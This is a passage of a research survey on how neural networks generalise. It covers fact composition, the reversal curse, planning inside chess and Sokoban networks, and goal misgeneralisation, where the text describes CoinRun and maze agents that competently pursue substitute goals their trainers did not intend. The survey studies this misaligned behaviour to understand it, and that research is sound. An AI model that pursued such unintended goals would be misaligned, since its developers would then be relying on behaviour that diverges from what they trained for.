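Wang and colleagues explain the late change by the number of items each solution must store, building on Varma and colleagues' work on circuit efficiency. With nine training conclusions for each practised fact, a network that memorises everything stores 40,000 facts and 342,000 conclusions, or 382,000 items in total. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so their ratio stays the same. In the experiments, enlarging the dataset in this way did not make generalisation come sooner relative to memorisation, but raising the number of conclusions per fact did. The idea of a critical dataset size therefore fits modular addition, where the rule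 takes the same amount of storage however many sums there are, better than it fits a task where the general solution must also store facts.

The result was different for comparison, in which the network stored facts such as people's ages and had to work out which of two people was younger. After grokking, it also succeeded on pairs of people whose ages it had seen only as separate facts. The lower layers look up both ages in parallel, and the upper layers compare them. Because the network looks up every age in the same layers, it can compare ages whether or not it practised comparing them in training.

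The network would score almost perfectly on held-out tests of both tasks, but only comparison extends to facts it hasn't practised combining. Wang and colleagues improved composition on unpractised facts by making some layers share their weights, which supports their explanation. Writing down "Michelle" as an intermediate step should also help, because the word would pass through the lower layers again. However, these were small networks trained on invented facts, and it is hard to know which facts a large language model has practised in which positions.

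### Facts that work in one direction

A model's access to a fact may also depend on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, even when the question used new wording. When they gave the name first, it could do so at most 0.1% of the time, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

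The training data included many paraphrases and gave the facts about some other people in both orders, but neither helped. Models could recall a stored fact in the order they had learned it, but almost never in reverse. But when Berglund and colleagues put a statement in the prompt, models could easily reverse it. They had learned how to reverse a statement, though they didn't apply this to stored facts.

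A similar pattern appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. Unlike the experiment with invented facts, this isn't a clean test, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

A fair test also needs a relation with a valid inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a true sentence doesn't always produce another true sentence. A model that learned that every robin is a bird would be generalising badly if it concluded that every bird is a robin.

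Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens of training text because of the long tail. A common fact probably appears in both orders, but a rare one may appear in only one. The researchers greatly improved results by also training models on reversed text in which names stayed intact. The training objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama, which was trained with a different objective, scored 0%.

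In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a billion-weight model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, report a new model design that overcomes the curse without special data. The curse therefore seems to come from particular ways of training and building models, and future systems won't necessarily have it.

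Large models now do much better, but the difference between directions remains. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without writing out any reasoning first, they could not recall 25 to 33% by the stricter standard.

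Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the answer, but not when it had to choose from a list. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the facts but have trouble recalling them. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and helped most with rare facts and reversed questions.

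This result may differ from that of the earlier experiment, in which the right name was no more likely than a random one, because GPT-3 had seen each invented fact in only one order, while a Wikipedia fact may appear in many places and in both orders. Choosing from a list is also easier than producing a name, since a model can sometimes rule out the wrong options. The multiple-choice results therefore don't prove that a model has stored a fact in a form that works in both directions, but they do show that a tester who asked only open questions would underestimate what it had stored.

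### Separating recall from reasoning in the weights

If recall and reasoning depend on different parts of a model's weights, removing one should leave the other largely intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the error rises as one moves the weights further in a given direction. (A direction here is a particular combination of changes to many weights.)

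For one memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change to the weights along them spoils the recitation. But each passage depends on different directions. Suppose that a shared skill has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, and that one memorised text has a curvature of 100 in a direction the other texts don't use. The average curvature is 1 for the skill and only 0.1 for the memorised text. So when curvature is averaged over plenty of data, the directions that serve single passages look flat compared with those that serve shared skills.

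The researchers split each table of weights, W, into simple pieces:

W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where the curvature of piece (i, j) is approximately λᵢμⱼ

Here vⱼ is a pattern in the signals entering that part of the network, and μⱼ measures how strong the pattern is across the data. Similarly, uᵢ is a pattern in the error signals that training sends back, and λᵢ measures its strength. The coefficient cᵢⱼ is the amount of each piece in the original weights. In three of the model's later layers, the researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total and deleted the rest.

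Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a set of passages from its training data. Afterwards it could recite 3.4% of them exactly. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on each type of task.

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
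| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic could be specific. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model reasoned in the same words as the original model and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. On a logic problem that the original model had got wrong, the edited model gave the right answer.

The edit also lowered accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on each country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78%. This fits Feldman's account, because a rare fact shares little with the rest of the data and needs weights of its own. The same method worked on an image network trained with 10% of its labels randomised. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5% of the false labels, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on held-out images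 rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The experiment shows that the tasks differ in how much they rely on weights that few other inputs use, but Merullo and colleagues don't conclude that arithmetic depends on memory and logic doesn't. A flat direction, meaning one that few inputs use, could hold memorised sums or the narrow heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, but it could also hold a precise algorithm that the model needs only for arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues mention research in which language models add using trigonometry, much as the small networks did in modular addition. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and they warn that further training might bring the deleted memories back.

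### The claim that language models mostly retrieve

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models approximately retrieve what their training text would say next, so what looks like reasoning is largely retrieved from other people's reasoning. In one test, his group replaced the names of the actions in block-stacking puzzles with unrelated words. The logic was unchanged, so a system that worked out its plans should have done about as well as before, but GPT-4 did far worse. OpenAI's later model o1, which reasons at length before answering, did much better than GPT-4 on the disguised puzzles, though not as well as it did on the originals.

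A sceptic could argue that models retrieve fragments, such as a typical step in a proof or a rule about even numbers, and combine them in new ways, without claiming that they store whole answers. Such a model would solve many new problems, but its success would depend on how familiar the fragments were, and it would be liable to go wrong where a familiar pattern led to the wrong answer. This account fits well with Gillen's example of models giving the standard answer to an altered riddle, and with the fine-tuned model that failed when face cards changed their values. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, includes a case in which a model had all the facts it needed. The prompt listed three fathers, their sons and their grandsons, and asked for one man's grandson. The model gave the three possible answers almost equal probabilities, which is close to guessing.

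The claim is weaker as an account of everything a model does. The logic results fit it poorly, because the edited model could hardly recite anything but reasoned about as well as before. So does a harder version of Wang and colleagues' comparison task, in which the network never saw some people's ages and had to infer them from comparisons with others. It answered 99.3% of the questions correctly, and Wang and colleagues found that it had worked out most of the missing ages and stored them. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024, did little or no better than guessing when they received the same facts in their prompts. So a network may reason well over facts it absorbed through long training while other models fail on the same facts in a prompt, although the reversal curse showed the opposite pattern.

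Merullo and colleagues regard models' growing number of successes on new tasks near the limits of human ability as strong evidence against memorisation in the strict sense. They are right about that, but, as with two-digit addition, a high score on new problems doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Nikankin and colleagues had to examine individual neurons to tell heuristics from an algorithm even for subtraction.

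Tests with altered puzzles are also easy to overinterpret. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a test and can solve 80% of problems it hasn't memorised. It scores 88% on the original test (40% plus 80% of the remaining 60%) and 80% on a version with every problem altered. The eight-point drop is evidence of memorisation, but the model can still solve four out of five problems without it. A model that relied only on stored answers would fall to chance. The size of the drop therefore matters more than whether there is one, and it only measures memorisation if the altered problems are no harder than the originals.

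### What a single label would mispredict

Suppose a company gives a language model a new contract and asks whether a certain clause applies, what the charges add up to, and which small supplier a certain person runs. The answer about the clause may well be the most reliable, because the text is in the prompt and the task is mostly logic. Someone who thought of the model as a memoriser would expect that answer to be the worst, because the contract is new. The sheep problem shows that a model can reason perfectly and still get the total wrong, whereas someone who thought of the model as a generaliser would expect it to add up the charges correctly if it reasoned well about the contract.

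The question about the supplier is hard because the fact is rare and the model may have read it only in the form "the head of this company is this person". The model might fail when asked directly, succeed after some reasoning, and pick the right company from a list straight away. The memoriser label doesn't capture this, because it implies that the model either has the fact or doesn't. An observer would predict more by knowing how common the fact is, which way round the training text gave it, and whether the model can reason before answering.

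These results support MacDermott's view that a system's position can differ from task to task, but only for knowledge and calculation. Gillen's argument requires practice to spread, and the results also show how it can fail to. Wang and colleagues' network was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of composition and still couldn't apply it to facts stored in the wrong layers. Gillen could fairly reply that a small transformer that answers in one pass is very different from a system that does research for months and writes down its intermediate results.

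## Whether trained networks plan or repeat learned responses

A system that gets around a closed road may have worked out a new route or followed a stored rule about closed roads, and its behaviour can look the same in both cases. Researchers therefore looked inside networks that play games, where the rules are exact and a good plan is easy to tell from a bad one. They found something like planning in two of these networks, along with learned responses that sometimes override it.

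*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "planning", having a plan and searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search is one way to produce a plan, by generating several candidates, evaluating their predicted results and choosing the best. A network that recalled a whole sequence from training would have a plan without having searched for it.

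### Tests for internal planning

| Test | What a planner should do | What a store of responses might do |
|---|---|---|
| Look for future steps in the network's internal state | Represent them before acting | Represent them too, if it recalls whole sequences |
| Alter that representation | Change its present action to suit | Change its action, if the later steps helped to select the response |
| Allow more computing time | Produce better plans | Gain little once it has recalled a response |
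| Introduce a new obstacle | Find another way to the same outcome | Repeat the old response, or use one stored for a similar obstacle |

To test whether a network represents future steps, researchers usually train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts some fact from the network's internal numbers. A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers also need to alter the representation and see whether behaviour changes. Recovery from new obstacles matters most to Gillen's argument.

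### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a network with a separate program for searching through possible moves. They used the network alone, a transformer with 109 million weights that processes a position once and rates every legal move. Any look-ahead had to happen within its 15 layers.

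The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each had one winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. If it looks ahead in this puzzle, the numbers for h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and ran Leela on the changed board. They then copied the numbers for a single square from that run into a run on the original board. They chose changes that affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the test would pick up more than simple heuristics.

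They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives to the correct move. In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the effect of the other squares, leaving out the changed square and the destination of the first move, which were bound to matter. Replacing the numbers for the most influential of these other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

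One connection in layer 12 often carries information from the destination of the player's second move back to the destination of the first. Setting this one attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the destination of the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

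A network that had memorised common sacrifices might also represent h4. But Leela has components that link each square to the squares one kind of piece could reach from it. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the components for the relevant piece from using information about the square where that piece would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while doing the same to the components for other pieces had little effect. So the network seems to work out what the piece could do after it lands, which wouldn't be necessary if the network were only recalling a sequence.

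Jenner and colleagues chose these puzzles because they were likely to need look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary play. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

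*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested that on 609 puzzles. Disturbing the squares involved in one line of play often led the network to choose the other line, as one would expect if it considers both. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting each player's turn as a move, though the probe was not very accurate at that distance. But the connection in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other kinds of puzzle. So even within chess, the network doesn't seem to apply the same procedure to every puzzle.

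### When a habit overrides look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same criteria. The evidence for look-ahead also appeared in the forgotten puzzles, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

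In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured keeping the player's king safe and reducing the opponent's threats. When they adjusted the numbers in a late layer to give less weight to those threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. Learned caution therefore explains many of the failures, although the researchers don't know exactly how the weights produce it.

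Barnett and Gillen's hypothetical chess program dropped its habit of keeping the bishops apart once it searched far enough ahead. Within a single pass through Leela, the network's cautious habit prevailed. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran the network with its external search program, the engine found the moves that the single pass had discarded, provided it searched for long enough. The network's caution only increased the amount of search needed. Both results fit Barnett and Gillen's expectation that planning overrides a habit as search increases.

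Overall, the late layers make the network much stronger. In a tournament between versions of the network, the full network had a rating of 2268 and the version that stopped one layer early had 1670. But the late layers can also overrule the look-ahead circuit, so an observer who had found the circuit and assumed that it determined the output would have predicted the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle.

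### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid with walls until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied a type of network that carries an internal state from step to step and does several rounds of computation before each move. It learned from rewards alone, and its makers gave it no search program or model of the game.

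Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read, from the network's internal representation, the direction in which a box would next leave each square. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When the researchers altered the representation in difficult levels, the agent's action changed as intended 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any direction that didn't immediately trap the box worked. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

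In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to impose whole routes on the agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's state to represent the short route as unused and the long one as chosen. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. For box routes, the success rate was 56 to 81%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time on average. The tests used 200 levels of each kind, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

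Taufeeque and colleagues found that letting the agent wait and compute for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%, and that its represented plan grew longer and more accurate during the wait. The agent had also learned to gain computing time by itself, sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box even though every step reduced its reward. When the researchers gave it six waiting steps first, about 75% of the early circling disappeared.

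The evidence on new obstacles consists of a few hand-built examples. Bush and colleagues show five levels in which a wall appeared partway through and blocked a planned route, and each time the network formed another route. In five other levels, a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route. The network switched to it in three and kept the old plan in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching, which would make it less reliable at improving a working plan than at replacing a blocked one.

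The network also formed plans in levels that didn't contain the agent, where nothing could carry them out. This looks like a habit of planning whenever boxes and targets are present. Shard theory allows for this combination of habit and planning.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the planning to particular weights. For each direction of movement, the network has internal maps of the board that mark planned box pushes in that direction.

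1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
2. One set of weights extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, usually in a straight line and turning where necessary.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along a route, which erases its last few steps and lets an alternative develop.
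4. Where routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Suppose one route from a box to a target is 24 squares long and another is 32, and each round of computation adds two squares at each end of both. The short route is complete after six rounds and the long one after eight. With three rounds per game step, only half of the short route is built when the agent first has to move, so it can help the agent to circle briefly while the rest forms. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the real network also favours short routes because they tend to connect first, without measuring their length.

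To check the account, the researchers wiped the contents of the 59 maps that hold routes, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 maps reduced it by 10.5%. They also used the account to modify the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. After they strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

Whether this counts as search is less clear. The 2024 study found no separate estimate of each plan's value. It also found no relation between the waiting time a level needed and the number of positions a standard search program would examine. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search explicitly. The 2025 study describes competing routes whose strengths act somewhat like values and calls the network a real example of a mesa-optimiser.

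The disagreement matters less once we see that the network's planning is made up of shallow rules, such as "if a box will be pushed right into this square, it will probably be pushed right out of it". The network applies the same rules to every square, and each round builds on the results of the last, so together the rules can find routes through levels it wasn't trained on. This reuse of rules is also the saving behind the compression argument for search. Gillen and MacDermott could both cite this case as support, because the network does plan and its planning consists entirely of learned patterns.

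Some evidence suggests that planning gives way to stored responses later in training. In the 2024 study, waiting steps became useful within the first 70 million training steps. Their benefit later declined slowly on medium levels but not on hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had developed better heuristics for when to wait. MacDermott's idea of amortised computation would predict something similar.

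This kind of planning may be unusually likely to develop in Sokoban, and in networks that apply the same weights to each square and repeat their computation. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another design and another game, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much shorter plan in a language model. In one example, Claude was given a line ending in "grab it" and had to write a second line that rhymed. Before it began the line, its internal state represented the word "rabbit", and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted one for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green"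 and didn't rhyme.

The model therefore represented a future word, and changing that word altered the words leading up to it. The switch to "habit" resembles recovery from an obstacle, but few words rhyme with "grab it", and a stored list could have supplied both "rabbit" and "habit". The "green" line suggests that the process steering towards a word doesn't check whether the word still serves its purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that such explanations hold only for the prompt examined, whereas an account based on weights applies to every input.

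### Good predictions without the general rule

A small transformer called OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Researchers could read the current board from its internal state, and altering that representation changed the moves it predicted. But reading and altering a representation doesn't show how the network computed it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, argues that the model works out the board from many separate rules, each covering a small area of the board.

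One such rule might be that when a disc lands on A4, with the other colour on B4 and its own colour on C4, the disc on B4 changes colour. A compact program would instead apply one rule along every line from every square. According to the post, OthelloGPT probably has no such program, though the evidence doesn't rule one out. OthelloGPT was trained only to predict legal moves, so it didn't need to plan a win. Its example suggests that a network can have an accurate picture of the world without a general method for producing it.

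In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained model had learned a general rule by adapting it to new tasks. They repeatedly fitted the model to small artificial datasets consistent with a theory, then examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should tend to extrapolate according to them. Their model predicted the orbits of planets well, but when they adapted it to related tasks, such as predicting forces, it did not recover the law of gravitation.

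A simple case shows how this can happen. If a planet moves round a circle by the same angle θ at every step, its position measured from the centre obeys

next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position

When θ = 60°, 2 cos θ = 1, so the formula correctly predicts that a planet that has moved from (1, 0) to (0.50, 0.87) will next be at (−0.50, 0.87). It contains no masses or forces, so it can't predict how hard the sun pulls on the planet. Real orbits are ellipses and would need a more elaborate shortcut, but the same principle applies.

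The adaptation could be partly responsible for the failure, because a small amount of further training may not bring out knowledge the model contains, much as the reversal curse can hide a stored fact. If the result does reflect what the model learned, it is evidence of a weakness that the planning tests can miss. A system could search well using a world model built from shortcuts, and its plans would fail where the shortcuts no longer held.

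### Which observations favour search

| Observation | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban plans reroute around a wall that appears partway through | Search | The old route no longer works, and walls never moved in training |
| Sokoban plans improve during waiting steps | Search | The level hasn't changed, so the gain must come from further computation |
| The chess network rejects a winning move that it had found | Stored responses, in the final choice | A general preference for safety overrides the result of look-ahead |
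| OthelloGPT tracks the board with many local rules | Stored responses | Each rule covers only a few patterns |
| The orbit model fails on related tasks | Stored responses | A general law of motion should have carried over |
| Future chess moves are present in the network's internal state | Both | They could come from calculation or from a remembered tactic |
| Claude represents a rhyme before writing the line | Both | It could choose the word by search or by association |

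The clearest evidence for search comes from a network with about 1.3 million weights that plays one game. The evidence for stored responses also comes from narrow systems, two of which had no task that required planning. This evidence does not settle what a large language model does during a long task.

### Planning through written reasoning

As Gillen suggested, a model that writes out its reasoning may plan even if it doesn't plan within any single pass through the network. Sandmann and colleagues compare this with a chess engine, because the language model proposes steps and guides a search through possible lines of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the successful lines, so it may come to store some responses that it once worked out in writing.

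Gillen and MacDermott disagree about how much this changes. Gillen would predict the system's behaviour from the planning algorithm, not from how the network alone generalises. MacDermott counts the patterns in written reasoning among the system's internal algorithms, and he asks whether competent planning needs new algorithms or just better execution of the ones language models already use. If better execution is enough, the larger system could keep the network's habits and gaps.

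The earlier results on disguised block-stacking puzzles and on recalling stored facts partly support each of them. In both cases, models that reasoned before answering did much better, but the weakness didn't disappear.

How far written search can overcome a habit depends partly on how strong the habit is. Suppose a model proposes the right approach on 5% of attempts and can recognise it when it appears. If the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of finding the approach within 20 attempts and a 99% chance within 100. If it proposes the approach on only one attempt in 10,000, 100 attempts give it a 1% chance. Longer reasoning would therefore overcome a mild bias of the kind Gillen expects planning to override, but would rarely find tactics the model almost never proposes, which is the case MacDermott describes. Gillen would add that a good planner's attempts aren't independent, because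 it can notice that it is stuck and deliberately try something different.

The calculation also assumes that the model can recognise a good approach. In chess, exact rules make checking easy, and external search can correct the network's caution. In open-ended research, a system may have no quick way to check an idea, so a habit that affects its judgement could persist however long it reasons.

Written plans are at least easy to alter. A tester could change one step partway through and see whether the later actions follow the change, or block the chosen approach and compare how well the model recovers with and without written reasoning. The obstacle would have to be unfamiliar, since the training data may include many accounts of people getting past the usual ones. The written reasoning may also omit some of the planning. Gillen points out that training encourages a model to use spare computation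 while it produces easily predicted words, and it could use that computation to plan ahead without writing the plan down.

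## Which goals form when generalisation is partial

A system that plans needs a goal. In Sokoban there was little doubt about the goal, because only putting boxes on targets solved a level. In many other tasks, several goals earn the same reward throughout training, so a system may learn one that its makers didn't intend. Under distribution shift, the system may keep its skills and competently pursue that goal even where it no longer matches the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

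### When several goals earn the same reward

Suppose a game character earns a reward for touching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" then earn exactly the same reward, however many levels the character plays, so which goal the network learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect the network to learn a substitute goal if that goal relies on simpler features than the intended one or brings reward more often along the way.

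A character that jumps into lava loses its reward whichever goal it has, so training corrects bad jumping in one level after another, but those levels never correct its goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise the agent just memorises sequences of actions. Second, some substitute goal must lead to the same behaviour as the intended one in training but to different behaviour later. They consider both conditions easy to meet in real problems.

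The substitute can win even when it fits the training data slightly worse. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on a result in Bayesian statistics which says that an idealised learner favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly

n × L + c × ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error and c is a measure of its complexity. Suppose the intended solution has an error 0.01 lower than the substitute's but a complexity 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, it saves 10 on the first term and loses 69 on the second, so the learner prefers the substitute. The intended solution takes the lead only at about 9,000 examples. If the two solutions have exactly the same error, it never does, and more data of the same kind won't help. Gradient descent is not this idealised learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat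 the resemblance between the two as a hypothesis.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The computer generates each level afresh, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

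It did sometimes touch the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repetition in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. A tester who didn't check how often an indifferent agent would pick up the coin by accident could have concluded that the trained agent wanted it more often than not.

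When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often, and placing it at random in more levels made this failure rarer still. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer earned the full reward. The agent did better as the region grew, but it surprised them by still using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. So the amount of variation needed to correct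 a goal differs between tasks, even between two simple games.

"Get to the end" is only one description that fits the CoinRun agent's behaviour, and the agent might instead have been looking for the wall. Its network had two outputs, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through, although the critic's estimate had been highest just before the wall. The actor had learned "move right" and the critic something closer to "be at the wall", so the two had learned different goals, and neither goal involved the coin.

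### What varied levels do and don't teach

The CoinRun agent had trained on a great variety of levels. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had measured the effect of such variety in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by training CoinRun agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and testing them on levels they hadn't seen. Two researchers also judged whether features inside each network made sense, for instance by consistently picking out the same kind of object. Every agent completed over 99% of its training levels. The table shows averages over two agents for each number of levels, and over both researchers' judgements.

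| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

When trained on 100 levels, the network seemed to have memorised how long each level took, using irrelevant background objects as landmarks. When trained on many more levels, it had to recognise enemies, saws and coins wherever they appeared. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to arise when the training data vary enough at the corresponding level of detail. They call this idea highly unproven, and their judgements of interpretability were subjective.

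Together with the moved-coin experiment, these results show that an agent's skill can generalise when its goal does not. An agent trained on 100,000 levels can complete 99% of unseen ones, which is clear generalisation by the standard of a held-out test. The agent in the repetition trained on just as many levels and still ran past the coin. Its training levels varied in layout but always had the coin at the end, so they prepared it for new layouts but not for a moved coin. A list of what stayed the same across the levels would therefore be more useful for predicting the agent's behaviour than the number of levels.

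### Keys collected for their own sake

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the reward as an end in itself. In another of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built, the agent picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

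The agent may have come to pursue keys because collecting them signals progress more often than opening chests does. Unlike "move right", collecting keys never matched the reward perfectly, because an unused key earns nothing. It was a good enough guide only while keys were scarce.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, an account of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a similar result. The agent had learned to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. The experimenter then removed every lock, so the agent could walk straight to the gem. The agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

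### A mouse whose aim depends on the maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found something more complicated than a single wrong goal in one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had always been within a 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

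To see whether the choice was random, they collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors. It used the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the distance from the split to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. If the mouse were only weighing the effort of each trip, the number of steps should matter instead, since it can't walk through walls. The mouse seems to have been more likely to pursue cheese that looked close.

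The researchers then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move where the paths split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. It changed in 11% when the replacement values came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

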